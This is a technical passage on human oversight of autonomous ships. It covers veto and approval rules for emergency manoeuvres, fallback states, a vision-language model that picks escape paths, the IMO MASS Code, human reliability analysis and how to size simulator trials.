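The two researchers replied to the fourth objection by adding data from two more scenarios. They again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). Critics have since added that every scenario involved a stuck valve, so the crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first one.

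Wickens and colleagues call it an open question whether the effect applies to complex real work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that level-of-automation scales are useful for design at all.

The first objection matters most to a ship designer because it separates two kinds of emergency. In the nuclear study, the automated procedure could not continue past the stuck valve, which is fairly similar to a handover in which the automation correctly reports a problem. The result is mildly reassuring for that case, but it offers little reassurance when the automation itself is wrong, for example because it has classified a drifting boat as moving. The laboratory experiments are more relevant to that second case, although they mostly tested students.

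### Three rules for who acts

MITRE, an American research organisation, lists the five levels that Endsley and Kiris used. The middle three match the rules a designer can choose between for an emergency manoeuvre:

| Rule | If the operator is silent | Result in the fjord |
|---|---|---|
| The operator starts everything, perhaps with suggestions | The ship keeps its course and speed | It hits the fishing boat five minutes after the alarm |
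| The machine proposes a manoeuvre and waits for approval | The ship keeps its course and speed | It hits the boat with the right manoeuvre on the screen |
| The machine acts unless the operator vetoes it | The ship carries out its manoeuvre | It starts to stop after 50 seconds |

If nobody answers, a system that waits for approval is no safer than one that leaves everything to the operator. It does help an operator who answers, because pressing a button to approve a turn is quicker than working one out, but it also makes automation bias more likely.

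Under the veto rule, the ship receives the same silence whether the operator agrees with the manoeuvre, is still reading the message, or has lost the radio link, so designers should not count silence as a second opinion. If operators' response times follow the curve fitted to the captains' survey, only about 3% would understand the situation within one minute, and 31% within two. Without the walk to the bridge, the figures might be 15% and 64%. Attentive people at a console did better in the ferry experiment, but one minute is still often too short for a considered decision.

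A ship can use different rules for different decisions, as in the 2024 draft of the MASS Code that Christensen and colleagues worked from. Under that draft, the navigation system could not change the voyage plan without the operator's approval. If the ship left the conditions it was designed for, it had to notify the operator and enter a predefined fallback state. People had to be able to override it at all times. This division makes sense because the ship can usually wait for an answer about its voyage plan, but it has to act in time to avoid a collision even if the operator hasn't answered.

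Another combination keeps the operator in practice by having them start every manoeuvre in ordinary traffic, with the machine acting only if they have given no order by the deadline. Being involved in these decisions should help the operator when the automation fails. It also takes up most of their attention, so one person probably could not supervise three ships this way, and much of the commercial case for automation would disappear.

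### Why stopping is not always safe

Christensen and colleagues point out that stopping a vessel to wait for a person is not always possible and can increase the risk. Unlike a car stopped at the roadside, a ship that stops its engines drifts with the wind and current, and its rudder loses most of its effect because little water flows past it.

| Fallback | Where it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
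| Slow down | Most places, if there is enough speed left to steer | Wind or current pushes the ship off its track, or a ship behind gets too close |
| Stop and hold position | Sheltered water, for ships with suitable thrusters | The ship blocks a channel or sits in another vessel's path |
| Stop and drift | Deep, open water | The ship drifts into shallow water |
| Anchor | Shallow water with a suitable seabed | The anchor drags or damages a cable |
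| Turn away | Wherever there is room on that side | The ship turns towards a hazard its sensors missed |
| Keep course and speed | Clear water, or where the other ship must give way | The other ship does not give way |

Traffic endangered the ferry in the NTNU experiment after it stopped, and drift endangered Viking Sky after it lost its engines.

Stopping also sets a second deadline, because the ship can drift into danger. A ship drifting at 2 knots toward a reef half a nautical mile away will reach it in 15 minutes. That may be enough time for a slow operator to respond, but not if the radio link is down for an hour.

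The right fallback therefore changes along the route. A designer can store one for each stretch, such as stopping in a wide fjord, or continuing slowly through a narrow channel until there is room to wait. The designer can account for known depths and currents in advance, but not for a diver or a burning boat that appears during the voyage.

### Choosing a fallback from a camera picture

Christensen and colleagues built a system to deal with such cases, in which the safe action depends on what an object means as well as where it is. It works in three steps after an alarm:

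1. Software identifies the water in a camera picture and draws up to 15 short, straight paths across it, each with a margin from the shore and other visible obstacles.
2. A vision-language model looks at the numbered paths and picks one, or chooses to hold position.
3. The vessel follows the path at 1 knot until the operator takes over with a joystick or the alarm clears.

If the model returns no answer or an invalid one, the vessel holds position. Restricting the choice to open water should prevent a bad answer from sending the vessel into a quay, but the vessel could still run over a diver.

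The researchers tested the choices on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They used AI to add the fires and signs to real pictures. At least 11 people judged each scene, and a choice counted as acceptable if at least 60% accepted it.

| Method | Acceptable choice | One of the best choices | Typical time to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, majority of three answers | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
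| Faster model, majority of three answers | 60% | 40% | 7 seconds |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | Almost none |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | Almost none |

The best model made an acceptable choice in 27 scenes, and holding position was acceptable in 18. With so few scenes, the true rates could plausibly be from 52% to 80% for the model and from 31% to 60% for holding position. The model is probably better, but by how much is uncertain. The results also suggest that a vessel that always stops would do the wrong thing more than half the time in scenes like these. The researchers chose scenes that are hard for simple rules, so stopping would be wrong less often in everyday traffic.

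For the ten fire scenes, the researchers also simulated how far the vessel would get from the flames in one minute. It ended 3.5 metres further away on average, with results ranging from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further. Keeping its course would have taken it 4.3 metres closer. The gain over holding position was small, since a vessel moving at 1 knot covers 3.5 metres in about seven seconds.

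The models had most trouble with small, inconspicuous hazards. Sixty-four percent of their answers about diver's flags fell in the worst quarter for scene understanding, compared with 1% of their answers about fires. The models sometimes gave sensible general advice, such as slowing down, without recognising the hazard. An operator who reads that advice could wrongly conclude that the ship's system has identified it.

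Five runs with a small research ferry showed that the whole sequence can work on the water. The researchers triggered the alarm by hand, the model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and an operator ashore then took control and docked the ferry. In the earlier ferry experiment, some operators had only 20 seconds before a collision, so a fallback that takes 30 seconds to choose would come too late for them. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably be faster and more accurate. But the tests started from rest in one harbour, so they are weak evidence of how the sequence would work on a loaded cargo ship at 15 knots.

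When the operator first moves the override joystick, the vessel adds half of the operator's order to the machine's full order, then shifts control to the operator over a set period. This makes the change smooth and lets the machine resume if the link drops. However, the vessel at first carries out only part of the operator's order, so an operator who does not expect this could think the controls are faulty. The display should show how much control the operator has at each moment.

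### What a fallback is worth

For two ships meeting head-on with an alarm at 3 nautical miles, the earlier time budget gave 38% of operators who are late. Without a fallback, all of those cases end in failure. With one, the share is:

> failures from lateness = share of operators who are late × (1 − chance that the fallback succeeds)

If the fallback succeeds in 80% of those cases, failures drop from 38% to 7.6% (0.38 × 0.20). If it succeeds in 68%, the share of the best vision-language model's choices that were acceptable, failures drop to 12%. This comparison is loose because an acceptable choice does not always prevent an accident.

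The calculation assumes that the fallback needs no more room than the operator's own manoeuvre. If the fallback has to begin at 2 nautical miles instead of 1.5, the operator has two minutes instead of three. About 69% of operators will not have answered by then, and failures rise to 14%. The 80% is also optimistic if the same problem affects both the operator and the fallback. In fog, for example, a poor camera picture may slow the operator, and the software has to use the same picture.

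False alarms add a cost. In the earlier illustration, one approaching ship in 100 was on a collision course, and most alarms concerned ships that would have passed safely. If the operator is equally likely to be late for a false alarm, and the ship acts on every alarm that gets no answer, it will make many needless manoeuvres:

| Distance at the alarm | Failures without a fallback | Failures with a fallback | Needless manoeuvres per accident prevented | Break-even risk of a needless manoeuvre |
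|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 38% | 7.6% | 7 | 15% |
| 4 nautical miles | 9% | 1.8% | 17 | 6% |
| 5 nautical miles | 2% | 0.4% | 29 | 3% |
| 6 nautical miles | 0.6% | 0.1% | 41 | 2% |

The last column gives the rate at which needless manoeuvres would have to cause accidents for the fallback to cause as many as it prevents. The risk from slowing down in the open ocean is far below any of these figures, but the risk from a sudden turn in a crowded strait might not be. If one such turn in ten caused a collision, the fallback would be worth having with an alarm at 3 miles but would do more harm than good with an alarm at 4.

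The break-even figures depend on when the ship decides to act, but not on how slow the operator is, because a slower operator lets through more needless and useful manoeuvres in the same proportion. The figures in the table are for a ship that never rechecks its prediction after the alarm. If it rechecks at 1.5 miles, just before it has to turn, the prediction is much more accurate. Fewer than one safe ship in 2,000 would still look dangerous, so almost all the needless manoeuvres would disappear. Rechecking does not fix persistent errors, such as an echo from a bridge that the software keeps classifying as a ship.

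It therefore makes sense for the ship to begin with a mild action, such as slowing down where that is safe, and to leave the turn or full stop until the last moment when it will still work. The mild action does little harm if the alarm was false and gives the operator more time if it was real.

### The conditionally unmanned bridge

MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a June 2026 agreement among four companies to study leaving the bridge of a 325,000-tonne ore carrier empty, but only during low-risk parts of a voyage, such as an open-ocean passage. Polaris Shipping operates the ship, Avikus makes the navigation system, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries will work out changes to the ship's design, and the classification society ABS (which sets and checks technical standards for ships) will review safety.

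According to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, the study will partly test whether the technology can reduce labour hours. Avikus expects unmanned bridges to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code, which is voluntary now and due to become mandatory in 2030. So far the companies have agreed only to study the concept and publish the results.

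The veto rule suits the open ocean. The water is deep, traffic is light and the ship has plenty of room to turn, so a needless manoeuvre is unlikely to do harm. Nobody has to watch an empty sea for hours, which Bainbridge argued people cannot do effectively. Officers who are resting or doing other work would rely on the alarm, much as engineers do when the engine room is unmanned at night.

The difficulty is how long the crew need to get back. Published estimates of response time for crew who may be asleep range from 10 to 20 minutes. At a closing speed of 30 knots, two ships cover 5 to 10 nautical miles in that time. A ship of this size is about 340 metres long, so it may need another 3.7 nautical miles to stop, even if it meets the IMO stopping limit of 20 ship lengths. The ship can detect another large ship at such distances, but usually not a small wooden boat, so it would have to avoid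 small boats without help.

Polaris plans to derive human response times from real crew operations and use them to set the boundary between manned and unmanned periods. This is better evidence than a survey of captains' memories. But today's ships always have an officer on the bridge who can tell the crew what is happening. The companies should also time officers who arrive at an empty bridge, and use a high percentile of the results.

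The crew also has to return before the low-risk period ends. A ship approaching a fishing ground or a traffic lane should call them early enough for them to build up a picture of the traffic, and should slow down or turn back if nobody comes. This handover is much easier than one in an emergency because its approximate time is known hours ahead.

### Real control and nominal control

Some researchers argue that a person who can technically intervene may still not be in control. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* presents this argument from *Safety by Design*, a 2026 book on automation and remote operations. Gunhild Sætren, one of the book's editors, says that human control requires real authority, situational awareness, time and a genuine ability to intervene. If any of these is missing, a person with an override or approval button only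 appears to be in control.

The time budget partly supports this argument. If 38% of operators are late, a rule that the ship must wait for approval makes some of them formally responsible for accidents they could not have prevented. Operators can also lack authority as well as time. The crews of the Lavik–Oppedal ferries are allowed to override the automation whenever they like, but their employer may face penalties if they do it too often.

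The article uses the 2009 landing of an airliner on the Hudson River as an example of control that engineers and trainers had prepared over decades. The two pilots had only minutes to respond after birds disabled both engines. The landing is a good example of training but a weaker one for supervising ships, because the pilots were at the controls and fully engaged when the engines failed. Stig Ole Johnsen, another of the book's editors, makes the same distinction, saying that people must step in "precisely when they are least engaged".

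One argument for letting the machine act first is that if people are slow to re-engage, a ship that waits for them will sometimes wait too long. A ship with a fallback that succeeds 80% of the time would fail in 20% of these encounters even if its operator never answered, compared with 38% for a ship that always waits. People also sometimes override good plans, as in the Norwegian simulator study.

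These figures favour the machine only if its fallback is reliable in the situations that trigger it. In this example, a machine that acts alone does worse than one that waits if its fallback succeeds less than 62% of the time. A machine that acts only when the operator is silent is safer than either, provided its manoeuvre leaves the operator room to do something better and does not create a new danger. This is a strong argument for the veto rule in emergencies and is compatible with most of what Sætren and Johnsen ask for. In The Maritime Executive's *Book Review*, Johnsen objects to the idea that removing people from the bridge or the control loop is enough to make ships safe.

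The remaining disagreement is about what companies will do with a good fallback. A centre whose fallback cuts failures from 38% to 7.6% might give each operator more ships. If the share of late operators then rose from 38% to 80%, failures would rise to 16%. More than half of the original reduction would remain, but operators would be in charge largely in name only. A centre that chooses this should say that the machine is making the emergency decisions, and should not blame an operator who had one minute to veto them.

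## Testing whether operators can intervene in time

Before an autonomous ship can carry cargo, its flag state (the country that registers it) has to decide whether the operator can step in when needed. A paper analysis usually comes first because it is cheap. Simulator trials follow, and once ships are sailing, their logs add evidence. None of these methods quickly produces a failure rate that an official can trust.

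### What the MASS Code requires

IMO adopted the voluntary MASS Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. Its provisions describe what owners and flag states "should" do. An autonomous ship should be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be. Operators should have "ample time", but IMO does not specify how long that is and leaves the applicant and the flag state to agree the criteria.

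Several provisions concern a person's ability to intervene. The tests in the last column are suggestions, not part of the Code.

| Subject | Provision | What an assessor could test |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | They should always be able and prepared to take over automated functions | Whether they are ready before the response deadline at any point in a shift |
| Master | One master is responsible for the ship at any time and has the means to intervene | Whether the alarm reaches the master, and whether the master can act on it |
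| Override | It is simple, works independently of the system it overrides and allows control immediately | Whether it still works when the navigation software has crashed |
| Remote operation centre | Operators know which systems they can control and where control currently lies, and two places cannot have control at once | Whether an operator notices an unannounced transfer |
| Fallback | The ship enters a predefined state when it leaves its planned operating conditions, without creating an intolerable risk | Whether the ship stays safe if nobody answers for an hour |

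Some designs would have trouble meeting these provisions. Officers asleep in their cabins do not seem "always" prepared to take over, so the owner of a ship with an unmanned bridge would have to argue that a long enough warning makes them prepared. The experimental ferry might fail the requirement for immediate control because it at first carries out only half of the operator's joystick order.

The master may work from a remote operation centre, but should be on the ship if anyone else is aboard. The position of master remains even when the master works ashore, da Luz writes in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. A master who takes command from ashore should have enough time to gain situation awareness first.

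The Code sets no limit on how many ships one operator may supervise, but it warns that if a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. An assessor could reasonably ask for a new trial then, because supervising more ships can slow operators down.

The applicant must also submit a summary of which tasks people perform and which machines perform, detailed enough for the flag state to judge the operators' workload. A test plan should cover unexpected inputs, system faults and the fallback. Operators should take part in realistic tests before the ship gets its certificate, and simulation should not replace full-scale testing. A provisional certificate allows the ship to sail in a limited area while these tests continue.

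### The timetable for a mandatory code

IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and to bring it into force on 1 January 2032. It plans to write the mandatory code in 2028, using results from an "experience-building phase" with the voluntary code. A working group was due to start designing this phase in December 2026.

These dates may slip. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS, 2026) records that IMO had aimed to adopt the voluntary code at the 110th session of its safety committee. IMO instead adopted it at the 111th.

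Classification societies will do much of the checking. One of them, DNV, stresses in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* that each concept still needs "a robust and well-documented approval case". So in practice, the applicant has to justify a response time for its own ship and centre.

### Human reliability analysis, step by step

Human reliability analysis examines how likely people are to fail at a task and why. Engineers developed many of its methods after serious accidents at nuclear power plants. Its main steps are to list the tasks, identify the possible errors, rate the conditions that affect performance and estimate the probability of failure.

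Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance*, provide an example of the first two steps. They studied a ship with a crew aboard that a remote operator controls. From reports of collisions in China, they extracted nine tasks:

1. Monitor the traffic.
2. Identify the other ship's condition and likely route.
3. Give audible warnings of its distance and route.
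4. Predict whether there is a risk of collision.
5. Decide whether to act.
6. Contact the other ship to learn its intentions.
7. Plan a manoeuvre.
8. Carry it out.
9. Watch the result.

Ten experts then discussed how each task could go wrong when the operator was ashore, which produced a list of 14 errors. The experts rated how often each error would happen, how serious it would be and how likely it was to escape detection. Zhou and colleagues combined the ratings into a score out of 100:

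| Error | Score |
|---|---|
| Poor coordination with the system and a failed handover | 70 |
| Misjudgement through lack of emergency experience | 61 |
| Confusing information on the screen | 53 |
| Poor seamanship | 52 |
| Failure to identify ships on the route | 51 |
| An order to the wrong ship (lowest of the 14) | 22 |

The scores only rank the errors, so a score of 70 does not mean that handovers fail 70% of the time. The errors ranked third, fourth and fifth have such close scores that another group of experts could easily order them differently. Ranking ship mix-ups last is also debatable, since people who work with ferries and remote control have warned that operators may confuse the ships they supervise.

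To get a probability, an analyst has to rate the conditions, such as the time available, the complexity of the task and the quality of the display. SPAR-H, a method from the American nuclear industry, starts with a standard probability of failure and multiplies it for each bad condition. For the operator in the fjord, the calculation could look like this:

| Step | Standard probability | Time barely adequate | Moderately complex | Probability of failure |
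|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what is wrong | 1% | × 10 | × 2 | 20% |
| Giving the order | 0.1% | × 10 | Not applied | 1% |

The operator has to succeed at both steps, so the overall probability of failure is 1 − (0.80 × 0.99), or about 21%.

A second analyst might rate the three minutes available as normal instead of barely adequate. The tenfold multiplier would then no longer apply in either row, and the result would be 2.1%. Either rating is defensible, because the captains' average of 2.9 minutes included a walk to the bridge that an operator at a console does not have to make.

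### How far to trust the estimates

Most published estimates for autonomous ships depend on expert judgement. *A hybrid human reliability analysis approach*, which also draws on it, estimates the reliability of remote control without a crew aboard at 0.888, which implies that the operator fails about 11% of the time. A single figure is of little use for an emergency, because the risk depends so much on the time available, as the NTNU ferry experiment showed.

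Cheng and colleagues note that most of these methods come from nuclear plants and other process industries, where an operator's role is fairly stable. The operator of an autonomous ship, by contrast, switches between watching and steering. Accident data are so scarce that the numbers come mainly from expert judgement. Cheng and colleagues cite one analysis of autonomous ships that found 22 possible errors and another that found 190, compared with 14 in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Differences in scope explain some of this variation, but an analyst clearly has a lot of freedom.

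Experts also have little experience of the job, because it hardly exists yet. All ten in the study by Zhou and colleagues had 2 to 15 years of experience at sea, but seven were academics. The researchers checked their model by changing the ratings slightly and confirming that the scores moved in the expected direction. This check tests the model's arithmetic but doesn't show whether the ratings match what operators do.

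The method's greatest strength is that a designer can use it before the ship is built, when changes are still cheap. The designer must list every task, which can reveal one that nobody has assigned. Comparisons are also more reliable than absolute figures, because an analyst who is too pessimistic about one display will probably be too pessimistic about another. An estimate of 21% is therefore a poor basis for approval, but such estimates may be good enough for choosing between two alarm designs.

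Trials can also correct the estimate. Suppose an analyst thinks the failure rate is 10% and gives this opinion the same weight as ten trials with one failure. If 50 simulator trials then produce two failures, the combined estimate is 3 out of 60, or 5%. Each new trial reduces the opinion's influence on the estimate.

Another approach, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), does not use probabilities. Analysts treat an accident as a failure of control and examine how each order could be unsafe. Hasbullah and Theotokatos (2025), in *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions*, apply it to a remotely operated ship. An operator could fail to send a necessary order, send the wrong one or send it at the wrong time. They also list equipment failures between the operator and the ship, such as an interface that blocks the override or passes on an outdated order.

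Each item can become a simulator scenario, so STPA is a good way to plan trials. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers commonly combine such methods with models of how operators think. A designer cannot use STPA to estimate how often an error will happen, though, and an analyst can still miss one. Hasbullah and Theotokatos, who worked from secondary data, list no case in which an operator keeps an order in effect for too long, although a rudder order that lasts too long can turn a ship into another vessel's path.

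### Designing a simulator trial

Operators respond faster when they know an emergency is coming, so a trial should have them work ordinary watches, with emergencies at random times and some watches without any. Each operator's response to their first emergency is the best evidence of how they would respond in service, so researchers should report it separately. Half the operators should start with a handover and half with a takeover, to balance the effect of practice.

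The test watches should be as long as real ones, and some should be at night. The people on duty should be those who will do the job, rather than the engineers who designed the display, who know it too well. Each operator should supervise as many ships as the centre wants approval for, and some emergencies should involve two ships at once.

The instructor should also make equipment fail in ways that are hard to notice:

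- **Link failures.** The picture freezes while the ship keeps moving, or the link drops just after the operator gives an order. The instructor records how long the operator takes to notice.
- **Unannounced mode changes.** The instructor can reuse the mode-confusion drills, including the runs with a real steering fault.
- **Missing alarms.** A boat approaches that the automation has not detected, and only the camera shows it.
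- **No answer.** The instructor tells the operator to do nothing, to test whether the fallback works alone.

A simulator may get the ship's movements or the link delay wrong, so the centre should repeat a few runs at sea. It can do this safely by having the operator steer a real ship over a real link in clear, open water while the operator's screens show a simulated hazard.

### Scoring speed and quality separately

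A response is in time if the operator's order takes effect before the last effective manoeuvre. Runs in which the operator never responded should count as late, because leaving them out makes the average look better than it is.

Navigators who do not know how long the operator took can judge the quality of the order by whether it removed the danger without creating another. A late operator may not have given an order, so the instructor can freeze the simulation at the deadline and ask what the operator would have done.

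Forty runs might produce these results:

| | Safe order | Unsafe order |
|---|---|---|
| In time | 30 | 4 |
| Late | 5 | 1 |

A centre could truthfully report that 85% of responses were in time, even though only 75% would have prevented the accident. An earlier alarm might help with the five orders in the table that were safe but late, but it would not by itself correct the four that were prompt but unsafe.

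### Lynch's behavioural markers

These scores show that an operator failed, but often not why. To find out why, trainers in other fields use behavioural markers, which are observable actions that indicate how well a team is working. Lynch developed markers for the people and machines that operate autonomous ships together by taking existing systems for human teams and adding markers for the machine. The first column below lists Lynch's nine categories, and the examples illustrate what an observer might look for.

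| Marker | Operator | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop communication | Repeats an important message and checks that the order worked | Confirms each order and reports if it has no effect |
| Decision-making | Considers the deadline before choosing | Offers options that are still possible |
| Leadership | Makes clear who is in charge of the ship | Shows who has control |
| Performance monitoring | Checks the automation's plan against the camera | Detects that its own sensors are failing |
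| Backup behaviours | Takes over a task the machine is doing badly | Starts the fallback if nobody answers |
| Adaptability | Changes the plan when the situation changes | Updates its proposal when the traffic changes |
| Situational awareness | Can say what each ship will do next | Tracks every nearby vessel |
| Shared mental models | Correctly predicts the automation's next action | Acts as its displayed plan indicates |
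| Trust | Checks doubtful advice and accepts good advice | Indicates when its advice is unreliable |

Rating the machine as well as the person stops an assessor from blaming the operator for everything. If the operator of a ship like Manawanui failed to check the control mode, the assessor would also record that the controls gave no warning when an order had no effect.

Observers can disagree, so at least two should rate each run independently. Some categories are also hard to identify by watching. An operator who calmly watches the screen may trust the automation for good reason or may not have understood the danger. The observer has to ask afterwards, and operators do not always remember accurately what they were thinking.

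### How many trials are enough

The acceptable failure rate depends on how often operators must intervene. If a ship needs ten urgent interventions a year and operators fail in 1% of them, it will have an accident about once every ten years. A fallback that works 80% of the time would reduce this to once every 50 years. An assessor can compare these figures with the accident record of conventional ships, which the Code uses as its standard.

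Showing that the rate is as low as 1% takes far more trials than most experiments have run. If every trial succeeds, the highest failure rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence is:

> highest failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of trials)

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Eight successes in a row are weak evidence, because an arrangement that fails 31% of the time would still produce them in one set of eight trials out of 20. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. If one operator fails, the total needed rises to 473, and if two fail, it rises to 628. Before starting, the centre has to choose the number of trials and how many failures it will allow. Otherwise it could keep adding trials until the result looked good.

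Even a good arrangement will often fail this strict test. If operators fail in 0.5% of emergencies, half the target rate, they have only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

The trials also take a long time. At an average of one emergency per four-hour watch, 299 emergencies need about 1,200 hours, or 30 weeks of full-time work in one simulator. Shorter watches would take less time but would make the emergencies less of a surprise.

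Repeated trials with the same people are worth less than the total suggests, because a slow operator tends to be slow every time. Statisticians adjust for this as follows:

> effective number of trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (trials per operator − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how similar one person's results are to each other. If ten operators do 30 trials each and the correlation is 0.1, the 300 trials provide only as much information as 77 independent trials. Even if no trial ends in failure, the results are compatible with a failure rate of almost 4%.

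Recording response times helps, because a response with two minutes to spare is better evidence than one with two seconds to spare. Suppose 40 operators all respond within the three minutes available, with a median of one minute and the same spread as in the earlier worked example. The number of successes alone is compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%. Fitting a lognormal curve to the times gives an estimate of 1.4% and an upper limit of about 4%. But the curve describes only people who are responding to the alarm, so it cannot account for an operator who never hears it.

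A flag state is therefore unlikely to get proof of a 1% failure rate from one centre's simulator. It could accept a weaker result, such as 59 trials without a failure, and, until there is more evidence, limit the ship to routes where the fallback is reliable.

### Logs and incident reports from working ships

Working ships could supply that evidence, including how often operators have to intervene, which a simulator cannot measure. Under the MASS Code, logs should contain enough detail to reconstruct what the ship, the operators ashore and the automation did. Owners should keep them for at least 30 days and give them to the flag state or accident investigators on request. The Code has no provision for publishing them, and 30 days is too short for studying rare events unless someone keeps the relevant records longer.

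Measuring the time operators need requires a log of when the hazard first appeared in the sensor data, when the alarm sounded, and when the operator gave each order. The log should also show the control mode, which station was in control, the state of the link, and whether the ship responded to each order. The Manawanui investigators had to infer the mode because they had no direct record of it.

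Incident reports can add what the operator saw and believed, and reports of near misses would cover mistakes that operators corrected in time. Companies would have to let operators report such mistakes without fear of penalty.

Companies have so far announced mostly vessel numbers, approvals and distances. Even if Nordic USV's 10,000 nautical miles without a crew aboard were accident-free, that record would be compatible with an average of one accident every 3,300 nautical miles. The override logs from the Lavik–Oppedal ferries could be more informative if the ferry company releases them, although those ferries have crews on board.

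IMO's experience-building phase is an opportunity to collect such records in a common format. A ship with one urgent intervention a month would record 24 in two years, and even if all succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. Fifty such ships would record 1,200 in that time, enough to test for a rate below 1%, but only if their owners log interventions the same way and share failures as well as successes.
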